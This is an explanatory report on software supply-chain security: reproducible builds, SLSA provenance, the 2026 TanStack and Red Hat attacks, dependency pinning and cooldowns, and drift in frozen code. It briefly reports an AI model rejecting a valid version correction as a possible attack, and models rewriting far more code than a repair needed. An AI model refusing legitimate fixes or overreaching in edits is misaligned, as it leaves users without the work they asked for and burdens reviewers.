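Debian has been working on making its packages reproducible for more than a decade, and other software is often much harder to reproduce. Jens Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. According to the July report from Reproducible Builds, they compared two automatic rebuilding tools and found only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published packages.

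They then tried a looser test, which uses fixed rules to ignore differences that don't matter. Where the source matched, the test accepted 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds and 78.9% of the other's. This is useful, but it is less simple than comparing hashes, because people have to trust that the rules never ignore a difference that matters.

For a frozen program, it also matters whether anyone can repeat the build years later. Denise Nanni and colleagues tested this on F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They succeeded with 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the versions were still reproducible. Three-quarters of the failed builds were missing a dependency.

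The invoice company could run into the same problem. If an auditor asks in 2031 whether the program on the server came from the 300 lines approved in 2026, the lockfile will list the right 43 packages, but somebody may have removed one from the internet. The company should therefore store copies of the packages and build tools along with the source. Without them, it can still compare the running program with the old hash, but it can't repeat the build.

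A small team can also set up two independent builds from the start. DevGuard, a security software project, builds its program on GitHub and again on a platform run for the German government, then compares the hashes. Its developers argue in a paper listed in the June report that this protects better against tampering than a signed record alone.

### What a signed record adds

A company that can't repeat a build can ask for a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build system produced a package. To check one, the company verifies the signature, then confirms that the hash in the statement matches the package. It must also compare the repository, source version and build system with the ones it expected. If it checks only the signature, it will accept a correctly signed package from the wrong project.

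SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify this statement. At Build Level 1 the statement exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge. At Level 2 a hosted build service signs it. At Level 3 the service must also prevent builds from affecting one another or accessing the signing key. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that users at Level 2 have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they trust the service instead.

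Many projects sign through Sigstore, a free public service, because it saves them from guarding a secret key for years. The build system proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log designed so that nobody can change or delete an old entry unnoticed. A project can watch the log for unexpected signatures in its name.

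| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching independent build | The package follows from this source and these tools | Whether the source and tools are safe |
| SLSA Build Level 1 | Somebody recorded how the package was built | Whether the record is true |
| SLSA Build Level 2 | A hosted service signed the record, which names the source | Whether something else interfered with the build |
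| SLSA Build Level 3 | The service also isolated the build and protected the key | Whether the source and build instructions are what the project intended |
| SLSA Source Track | Which review rules applied to a change, and who took part | How carefully the reviewers read it |
| Sigstore's log | A signature existed by a certain time, under a certain identity | Whether the owner of that identity meant to sign |

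The Source Track, a newer part of SLSA, covers the history of the source code. Combined with a build record, it could connect the invoice program on the server to the pull request that the colleague approved.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack is an open-source project that publishes JavaScript packages for building websites. One of these packages is downloaded more than 12 million times a week. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to the project's postmortem (reported in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*). The code stole passwords and keys from the computers of developers who installed it, and used those credentials to spread to other projects.

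All 84 versions carried valid provenance because TanStack's own build system had produced them. The attestations correctly named the repository, branch and build process, but nothing in them would reveal that the attackers had run their own code inside the build system. A user who compared every field with its expected value would have accepted the packages.

Outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes and told TanStack, whose own alerts had not caught it. The malicious code had accidentally broken some tests, and TanStack said the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. By the end of the day the malware had spread to 373 versions of 169 packages, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

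Unit 42 describes the packages in the attack as having valid Level 3 provenance, which would mean that SLSA's strictest build level had failed. SLSA replies that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, and that the build system did not isolate builds as Level 3 requires. The reply is convincing, despite SLSA's interest in defending its own scheme, because the written requirements forbid the kind of interference that the attackers relied on. SLSA also concedes that its scheme does not cover the mistake in TanStack's settings that let the attackers in.

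An independent rebuild would probably have exposed the attack. Somebody building from TanStack's real source on an unaffected machine would have gotten a clean package with a different hash. But this would have helped only users who waited for the rebuild before installing, since the malicious versions were available immediately. The build system had also marked both runs that published the packages as failed, which was a simpler warning sign. SLSA suggests that projects set up an alert for any package that comes from a failed run.

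A rebuild might not have caught the next such case. On 1 June 2026, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without any review. At least 32 packages were then released with valid provenance attestations. Because the malicious code was in the repositories, rebuilding from the version named in the attestation could have reproduced it exactly. A user who also required evidence of code review would have had grounds to reject these packages.

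The invoice company therefore needs to know that the build used the version the colleague approved, and that nothing else went into the build. It can check the first by comparing the source hash in the attestation with the approved hash. For the second, it has to trust the build service or repeat the build somewhere else.

After an attack, a company may also have to show that the attack did not change its code. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says that the TanStack attack reached the company on 11 May. The security firm Mandiant began an investigation on 1 June and found no evidence of tampering in the code that Grafana Labs delivers to users. A company that can rebuild its program from approved source and get the same hash could check for tampering much faster.

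### Trust in the compiler

Rebuilding a program also depends on the tools used to build it. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could be altered to add a hidden weakness to certain programs as it compiled them. The compiler could also detect when it was compiling its own source code and add the same behaviour to each new version. The source code of the programs and the compiler would then be clean, and a person who read every line would find nothing.

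An ordinary reproducible build doesn't help here. If two people compile the same source with the same compromised compiler, they get the same compromised program, and the hashes match.

David A. Wheeler, who also wrote the analysis of Heartbleed, set out an answer in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method uses a second compiler from a different origin to check the first. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be what you get when A compiles S. The check then has three steps:

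1. Compile S with T. The result, B, should behave as S describes, but its bytes will differ from A's because T translates code in its own way.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B contain different machine instructions but follow the same rules, so they should turn S into identical output, and C should equal A. If A has been secretly adding code to itself, that code is not in S. T is unlikely to have added it to B, so it should be missing from C, and the comparison should fail.

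T may be slow or have faults, provided the faults don't affect how it compiles S. It may even be malicious, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick as A. This is a much weaker requirement than a compiler known to be perfect. Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate trick of this kind.

A match would not reveal a backdoor in S itself, and the computer running the test has to be trustworthy. The method also requires reproducible builds, meaning that compiling the same source twice must give identical output. Debian's temporary exceptions for GCC are therefore a bigger problem than most of its other exceptions.

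The invoice company depends on the people who build its tools for this kind of assurance. Its JavaScript goes through a build tool and then runs on Node.js or Bun, which other people compiled. Checking all of these tools would cost far more than the program is worth. The TanStack and Red Hat cases also show that the attackers of 2026 had much easier ways in, so the company would do better to protect its accounts and build service first.

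### Why the chain starts at the committed source

The company might treat the prompt as the real source, because a model turns a prompt into source code as a build turns source code into a program. It would then store the head of accounts' request and the model's name, and regenerate the 300 lines whenever it needed them.

A model can't reliably recover lost source code by generating it again, because it may write different code each time, and the reviewer would not have read the new version. A compiler, by contrast, can rebuild a lost program exactly if someone has kept its source code and build environment.

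Thinking Machines Lab showed that special software can make a model's output repeatable, but anyone trying to reproduce it would need the same model, the same software and the complete input. Most companies use models that run on a provider's servers, where the provider can update or withdraw them. The input is also more than one prompt, because a coding agent reads files, runs tests and responds to corrections, all of which affect what it writes next. Nobody could recreate Sumner's translation of Bun, for example, by typing in his first request.

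Others can therefore check the chain only from the point where somebody commits the code, or saves a specific version of it in the repository. After that, the build works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the 300 lines.

A record of the model and prompt is still worth keeping. If the company later learns that a model often mishandles negative amounts, it can find all the programs that model wrote and have someone check them. The prompt also shows what the head of accounts asked for, so an investigator can tell whether a mistake came from the request or the model.

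Projects differ in how they label AI-written changes. The label is usually a line at the end of the commit message, the note that developers attach to a change. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a "Co-Authored-By" line naming Claude unless the user turns it off. In its documentation, the Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version. It forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because contributors use that line to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and only a person can do that. Debian's new policy only encourages disclosure.

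Such labels depend on the honesty of whoever writes the message, since anyone can delete one or add a false one. Unit 42 reports that the TanStack attackers gave "claude" as the author of a malicious commit, with an address that made it look like the work of Anthropic's tool. A reviewer used to routine updates from an AI agent might have found nothing odd about it. Signing commits would show which account or key approved the message, but a person can sign code that a model wrote, and a thief can sign with a stolen key.

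The invoice company should therefore not use labels to decide which changes need review. If it sent only AI-labelled code to the colleague, a programmer in a hurry could avoid review by deleting one line from the commit message. It is safer to require approval for every change and keep the label as background information for the reviewer.

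## What pinning dependencies protects against, and what it leaves open

Even if nobody tampers with the build, most of the code in the finished invoice package comes from strangers. The three packages that the model picked depend on 40 more, and the colleague who approved the 300 lines has read none of these 43 packages. If the packages averaged 1,000 lines each, reading them at Fagan's rate of 125 lines an hour would take 344 hours, and the next round of updates would add more to read.

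A package deep in this tree can do as much harm as one near the top. In an ordinary JavaScript program, every package has the same access as the program, so a tiny package that pads text with spaces could read the database password. An attacker can pick whichever of the 43 packages is easiest to take over, which may be one the head of accounts has never heard of.

The invoice program is small by JavaScript standards. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports that the median GitHub project in its sample used 11 packages directly and 150 transitively. Including packages used only for building and testing raised those figures to 23 and 848. The extra packages matter because malicious code in a build tool can change the finished program.

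### Ranges, exact versions and lockfiles

JavaScript packages have three-part version numbers, such as 4.1.0. By convention, authors raise the first part for changes that may break other programs, the second for new features and the third for fixes. Developers can therefore specify a range of versions instead of a single one. When a developer adds a package, npm by default writes a range such as "^4.1.0", which allows any release from 4.1.0 up to, but not including, 5.0.0. An attacker who takes over a package can label a malicious release as a small fix, and it will fall within the range.

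Suppose the invoice company rebuilds its program next month. What it gets depends on what it has written down:

| What the company keeps | The currency package | The 40 transitive packages |
|---|---|---|
| A range for each direct dependency | Usually the newest release below 5.0.0 | Whatever their own ranges allow |
| An exact version for each direct dependency | 4.1.0 | Whatever their own ranges allow |
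| A full lockfile with hashes | 4.1.0, with the same contents as before | The recorded versions, with the same contents as before |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that a list of packages and versions is not a lockfile unless it also records hashes. The hashes let the installer refuse a file whose contents have changed, even if its name and version are the same.

A lockfile covers only the project that owns it. The currency package may have its own lockfile, but npm does not pass it on to the invoice program. When somebody at the company regenerates the invoice program's lockfile, npm again chooses releases from the ranges, so a careless regeneration can replace dozens of packages at once. Only 44% of the GitHub projects in the sample had stored a lockfile with their code.

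### A bad release or a missing fix

An attack on LiteLLM, a popular Python package for connecting programs to language models, shows why people pin dependencies. Attackers published malicious releases that stole passwords and keys as soon as somebody installed them. PyPI blocked the package two hours and 32 minutes after the upload, but by then people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious releases more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 over the same period. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version. A company that installed from a lockfile created before the attack would have been safe.

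The same lockfile would also have kept out a good release. If someone discovers that a specially written invoice can make the invoice-reading package run an attacker's commands, the fix will come in a new version, and the company will stay exposed until it updates. Research cited by Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. The old packages may not have caused those issues, since a neglected system probably has other problems, but the finding fits what happened to sites that were slow to fix Heartbleed.

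He and his colleagues point out that many accidental vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, while malicious code can do harm immediately. This is a good reason not to install every release on its first day, but a much weaker reason to leave the invoice program's packages unchanged for three years, because researchers will keep finding and publishing flaws in those versions.

### What "Pinning Is Futile" tested

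Before this study, there was little evidence on how much pinning helps. The researchers worked out what npm would have installed for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They did this once with each project's real version requirements and once with every direct dependency pinned to the lowest version its range allowed. They kept the requirements the same all year, so the simulation shows what happens when nobody updates anything by hand.

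| Average per project, over the five dates | Real requirements | All direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Version ranges anywhere in the tree | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Packages present in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

The study uses the first row to measure exposure to malicious releases, because each version range could let in a new release that nobody decided to accept. Pinning reduced that exposure by about 1%, while the number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose by about 27%. Pinning a project's 11 direct dependencies doesn't change the version ranges of its 150 indirect dependencies.

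Pinning helped small projects more than large ones. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of ranges by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n), where n is the number of packages in the tree. For the invoice program's 43 packages, the change is −0.203, so pinning the three direct dependencies would remove roughly 18% of the ranges (e^−0.203 ≈ 0.82). For a project with 1,000 packages, the change is +0.061, so pinning would increase the number of ranges by about 6%. The estimated effect switches from a decrease to an increase at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that big.

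Pinning some versions can leave more ranges than before because it can stop npm from sharing one copy of a package. Suppose the invoice program accepts any version of the currency package from 4.1.0 up to 5.0.0, and the invoice-reading package needs at least 4.3.0. One copy of version 4.3.0 satisfies both. If the company pins its own requirement to 4.1.0, no single version satisfies both, so npm installs two copies. Each copy comes with its own dependencies and their ranges, and in a large tree these can outnumber the ranges that pinning removed. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so there pinning causes conflicts that a developer has to resolve, but it shouldn't increase the number of ranges.

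Two features of the method probably make pinning look worse than it is. The simulation pinned each package to the lowest version allowed, whereas a developer would normally choose a recent one, so the pinned projects began the year with unnecessarily old code. Counting ranges may also exaggerate the danger to large projects. A second copy of the currency package raises the count, but an attacker still has only one project to break into, unless that copy brings in packages the project didn't already have.

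### Whether the result applies to lockfiles

He and colleagues recommend that application developers store a full lockfile, although their paper's title might suggest that fixing versions isn't worthwhile. The increase in ranges comes from leaving transitive dependencies free to change, and a lockfile fixes their versions too. As long as the invoice company installs from its lockfile, a malicious release of any of the 43 packages can't be installed automatically.

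The drawbacks of pinning do apply to lockfiles, and they may be greater. In the simulation, a project with pinned direct dependencies still received fixes automatically for many of its transitive ones. A lockfile holds back those fixes too. The study didn't simulate lockfiles, so its figures don't show how large this effect is, but a company that freezes all 43 packages has to watch every one of them for security problems.

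The researchers also tested whether the maintainers of a few important packages could protect everyone else. They mapped about 1.6 million npm packages and imagined an attacker taking over one of the 1,000 most influential. On average, the attack would affect 1.93% of all npm downloads. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update, the average would fall by 30%, to about 1.35%. If they could also pin their transitive dependencies and pass the whole list on to their users, it would fall by 76%, to about 0.47%. Doing this for just 20 packages could cut the average by half.

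npm would have to change before maintainers could pass on such a list. The simulation also assumes that they review each update immediately and recognise every malicious one, which is hard to believe after the experiments in which reviewers missed half of the planted flaws or more. The idea is still attractive, because paying 100 teams to read updates carefully is more realistic than expecting every company with an invoice program to do it. But the invoice company can't arrange this on its own.

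### Waiting before an update

A malicious release of a popular package usually does its damage in the first hours, before anyone notices it, while the risk from a missing fix tends to build up over time. A company can take advantage of this difference with a cooldown, which means setting its tools to ignore each new release until it has been public for a few days, in the hope that somebody will have caught a bad one by then.

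William Woodruff, who made the case for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten prominent attacks from the previous two years. In eight of them, the attackers' window of opportunity was under a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). One of the ten was an attack on the npm packages chalk and debug, whose malicious versions were available for roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Woodruff estimated that waiting a week or so would reduce exposure by 80 to 90%, as quoted in Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026). Ten cases are too few for a figure that exact, but later attacks were also caught quickly. PyPI blocked a malicious release of the Telnyx package after three hours and 42 minutes, and outsiders spotted the TanStack attack in about 20 minutes. GitHub also cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026,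 in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the malicious versions that were soon withdrawn.

These are all attacks on well-known packages, which many people watch. *Pinning Is Futile* cites research from 2020 in which malicious packages stayed available for an average of 209 days. Attackers in those years often published packages under names similar to those of popular ones. Such lookalikes have fewer users to notice a problem, and detection has probably improved since. But some of the invoice program's 40 transitive packages may be just as obscure, and a three-day wait would do little if nobody looked at them for months. A cooldown is also no defence against a patient attacker, since the xz backdoor went undiscovered for about five weeks. GitHub warns that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system.

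GitHub offers cooldowns in Dependabot, a tool that opens a pull request when a project's dependency has a new version. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular projects that used the tool. Of these, 135 (9%) adopted cooldowns in the ten months after the option appeared in July 2025. None gave them up completely, but a few removed them from part of their configuration, usually because GitHub didn't yet support cooldowns there and the setting stopped Dependabot from working.

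Security was at least part of the reason for adding a cooldown in 83 of the 92 projects whose motive the researchers could establish. In 43 of those, a developer was responding to a warning from an automatic checker, which suggests that such warnings lead many teams to add cooldowns. Most projects set the same delay for all dependencies, and seven days was by far the most common choice. The study did not measure whether any of these cooldowns stopped an attack, so the popularity of seven days is not evidence that it is the right delay.

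In July 2026, after the period covered by the study's data, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says that the wait applies only to ordinary updates and that pull requests for security fixes still open immediately.

Cal Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that cooldowns work only because less cautious people install the bad release first. Woodruff replies that the companies that wait depend mainly on security firms, which make money by finding malware quickly. Both are partly right. In the LiteLLM case, PyPI received 13 reports from worried users, the first after an hour and 19 minutes, and says the reports sped up its response. In the Telnyx case, reports from a group of trusted reporters triggered an automatic block. If every company waited a week, the security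 firms would still scan new releases, but fewer users would be there to report problems.

Paterson would prefer registries such as PyPI to hold each new release for a while before distributing it. Researchers could scan it during that time, and the package's real maintainers would get a notice about a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agrees that this would be better, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it. Readers of Brockmeier's article objected that urgent fixes would need a way around the delay, which a malicious maintainer could also use.

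### What the wait costs

Dependabot's exemption for security fixes works only if somebody has published a warning about the flaw. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, explains that Dependabot opens a security update only after that warning appears. If the maintainers of the invoice-reading package fix a dangerous flaw and publish the warning ten days later, their release at first looks like any other, and a company with a seven-day cooldown will ignore it for a week. Attackers can meanwhile compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was, and one of Brockmeier's readers noted that language models have made this much quicker.

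Some projects deal with this by exempting particular packages. Tanaka and colleagues found five cases. The reasons included the need for rapid fixes to encryption code and trust in packages from the same organisation. The invoice company could exempt its database package for similar reasons, but it would then also get any malicious release of that package on the first day.

Most companies take so long to update that a few extra days hardly matter. The Java study found that many projects adopted security releases very late even when they used Dependabot, because a developer still had to merge the pull request. An industry report cited by Sharma and colleagues found that the median dependency in companies' live services was 278 days behind its latest major version. If the colleague at the invoice company takes a month to approve an update, cutting the cooldown from seven days to three will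 help very little. The company would gain more from deciding who reads the security warnings and how quickly that person must act on them.

### Packages that do not exist

Pinning protects a project only if the model chose sensible packages. Sometimes it names one that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices that models often invent a certain name can register it and publish malicious code there, and the next developer who follows a model's advice to use that package will install it. A 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models of 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

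Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6 to 5.0%, and the one open model was no longer worse than the others. The lowest rate, 3.63%, was close to the best model's 3.59% in the earlier study. For JavaScript, the range was 1.7 to 2.9%. All five models now have successors. They also answered from memory, whereas a coding agent that tries to install an invented package gets an error and can pick another, unless somebody has already registered the name.

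That seems to be uncommon so far. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as packages within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models, though the registries block some of these names.

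A lockfile doesn't protect against this, because it would record the malicious package's version and hash just as it would any other package's. But this is one of the easier risks for a human reviewer to handle. The invoice program has only three direct dependencies, and the colleague can look each one up in a few minutes to see whether it is an established project.

### Old and vulnerable versions

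A model can also choose an unsafe version of a real package. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by AI agents and by people. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents' choices were also harder to fix, because 37% of them needed a major upgrade, which may break the program, compared with 13% of people's.

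The bigger difference was in repairs. The agents' changes removed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while the people's removed 1,975 and introduced 659. But the two groups may have been doing different jobs. If teams gave security updates mainly to people, people would remove more vulnerabilities even if both groups chose equally well.

Agents rarely add packages. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests did so, and that the agents named a version in three-quarters of those cases. The researchers count naming a version as good practice, but it is less reassuring if the version comes from the agent's training data, which may be a year old.

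Sharma and colleagues tested this in autumn 2026 with two newer models. They gave the agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning any packages. They then checked whether the version an agent asked for allowed the latest release. The table counts the runs in which it didn't, leaving out runs in which the agent never used the expected package.

| Source of the packages | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
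|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The results depend mostly on whether the agent looks the version up. With npm, agents usually run a command that fetches the latest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs builds and tests, has no such command, so both models used version numbers from their training data, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. Excluding GitHub Actions, the overall shares fall to 10% for Claude and 22% for DeepSeek. Outdated versions aren't necessarily vulnerable, and some were chosen deliberately because a newer one would not have worked with the rest of the project.

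The invoice company's three npm packages are therefore probably recent, although 17 runs is a small sample. The files that control its build deserve a closer look. A label such as "v4" in those files does not pin a component, because whoever controls the component can move the label to different code. PyPI recommends naming the exact commit instead.

Sharma and colleagues also built a tool, YUL, that blocks an agent from specifying an outdated package version and gives it the latest one. It corrected 39 of Claude's 42 outdated runs and 52 of DeepSeek's 54. In two of the three failures with Claude, YUL did not detect a package declared in an unusual way. DeepSeek sometimes rejected the correction as a possible attack because it did not recognize the new version.

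Always requiring the latest release conflicts with a cooldown. During the two and a half hours when LiteLLM's newest release was malicious, a tool like YUL would have steered agents towards it. Some package managers already allow a compromise. The Python package manager uv, for example, can ignore releases less than three days old and choose the newest one that remains, and developers can override the limit if they need an urgent fix.

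## When reviewed code no longer fits its surroundings

A lockfile and an approved hash can keep the invoice program unchanged for years. Meanwhile the company finds new suppliers, the bank updates its systems, and attackers learn new methods. Drift is the growing mismatch between frozen code and the data, systems and requirements around it.

### How unchanged code goes wrong

Drift can start with the data, for example when a field in the electronic invoice format is renamed. Outside services change too. If the bank starts rejecting payment instructions that lack the supplier's address, the program's payments will fail. A new rule can also make correct code wrong, as when the company lowers the limit for automatic approval from $10,000 to $5,000. Old designs become unsafe as attacks improve, as happened to code that relied on MD5.

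Some of these changes stop the program, so people notice them, but others let it keep running. Suppose the company has only bought from American suppliers. Each invoice includes a currency code, but the program never reads it. Two years after the approval, the purchasing department signs up a British supplier, which sends an invoice for £9,000. The supplier is on the list, the purchase order is also for 9,000, and 9,000 is less than 10,000, so the program approves the invoice. The bank pays in the currency of the supplier's account. At $1.30 to the pound, the company has spent $11,700 without a clerk seeing the invoice.

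The hash still matches, and the program would still pass all 500 tests. The colleague who approved it was right to think that every amount was in dollars. Whoever signed up the British supplier probably didn't know that a program depended on that.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

A failure of the same kind destroyed Ariane 5, a new European launcher, on its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its guidance failed about 30 seconds after lift-off, and it broke up moments later. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

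The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit's sensors before launch. This function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for very large values. It then converted the value to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed safely below that limit while the function was running. Ariane 5 took a different path and gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value passed the limit and the conversion failed. The rest followed within about three seconds:

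1. The backup unit met the error first and shut down, as its specification required.
2. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down less than a tenth of a second later.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned too sharply, broke up and triggered its self-destruct system.

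The alignment function had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run on for about 40 seconds so they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped at the last moment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this, but the project kept the function anyway. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4, which is much the same reason people freeze reviewed code.

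Engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables that could cause one, but they protected only four to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin made the other three safe. For the horizontal value, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The source code did not record their reasoning, and the board found that the volume of other documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers.

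Later checks missed the problem because nobody tested the real unit with Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier didn't test for it. Engineers simulated whole flights using software models in place of the real units, partly because they considered the units already proven. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

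The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives, and give the documents that justify code the same attention as the code. The colleague reviewing the invoice program could have written "all amounts are in US dollars" beside the approval. But people may not read such a note or keep it up to date. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 63.2% of AI-written pull requests changed code without updating any documentation, though many small changes need no update. A safer option is to have the program check the currency and refer any invoice not in dollars to a clerk.

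How the program responds to a failed check also matters. Ariane's software detected its error but responded by shutting down, and the backup was no help because it had the same fault. The invoice program can safely stop because clerks can take over.

### What a change does to the old approval

Adding a currency check produces a new program with a new hash, which the old approval does not cover. The reviewer usually sees only the changes and relies on the earlier approval for the rest. This saves a lot of reading, but new lines can change the effect of old ones.

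Suppose a programmer adds a line to handle British invoices by converting the amount to dollars just before the spending check. An invoice for £5,000 becomes 6,500 and passes. Further down, an unchanged line copies the converted amount into the payment instruction, and the bank sends the supplier £6,500. The conversion itself is correct, so to find the mistake, a reviewer has to look for every other place where the program uses the amount.

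If the company asks a model for the change, the model may rewrite much more than it needs to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small errors in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One function needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Across the models, asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced unnecessary editing by about a third and slightly raised the share of successful repairs. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the study, but the request adds only a few words to the prompt. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) suggests that models edit too much because they are better at writing a solution from scratch than at making a small repair.

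Unnecessary code can also be wrong. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a program that decodes position reports and needed one new check on message length. A model added six checks, one of which made the program misread part of the timestamp as a status code in certain incomplete messages. The tests still passed because none of them used such a message.

A change in the programming language can force a rewrite. In Python 2, dividing the whole number 7 by 2 gives 3, but in Python 3 it gives 3.5. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested 11 models on modernising old code. When the code contained traps like this, the rewrite behaved differently from the original 39.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for code without traps.

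Regenerating the program from a written request replaces everything, including the lines that the colleague checked. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) measured how much behaviour survives this at Meta in *AfterVibe*. A model wrote a detailed specification from the record of a coding session, and a second model, which had not seen the resulting code, tried to recreate it from the specification. Of 68 attempts, 54% passed all three checks: tests, a list of required behaviours and an overall comparison with the original. Developers' own summaries worked less well as specifications. Revising the weak specifications raised the average score from 5.06 to 5.74 out of 6, although the researchers kept the best of up to four attempts.

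Paltenghi and Chandra hope that people will eventually review specifications instead of code. That would help the head of accounts, who can't read JavaScript. But nearly half of the first attempts fail at least one check, so approving a specification should not count as approving any program a model writes from it. The colleague should review a regenerated invoice program as a new one.

A series of small updates has a different weakness, which is that mistakes can carry over from one update to the next. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten coding agents build 73 software features in stages, without telling them whether earlier stages had worked. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. The agents rarely broke what already worked. More often they built on their own earlier mistakes, which they failed to notice in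 about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) also found that agents almost never repaired the test failures they inherited.

A reviewer who reads only the latest changes won't see those older mistakes either. Fagan's 5% rule for repeating an inspection would help, because it would require a full review of the invoice program after any change of more than 15 lines. The company could also add up the lines changed since the last full review, so that the rule still applies when ten small updates together exceed that limit.

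### Comparing a change with its purpose

Meta has tried to measure whether an AI-written change does what the developer wanted. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, also use the word "drift", but for the gap between a developer's intent and the code an agent writes, which can exist on the first day. Their system estimates it in three steps:

1. A model works out the intent from the developer's conversation with the agent, the title and description of the change, and linked documents. It does not see the code.
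2. A model describes in plain language what the code changes, without seeing the conversation or the description.
3. A model compares the two accounts and gives a score from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100. Unmet requests raise the score, and so do risky changes that nobody requested.

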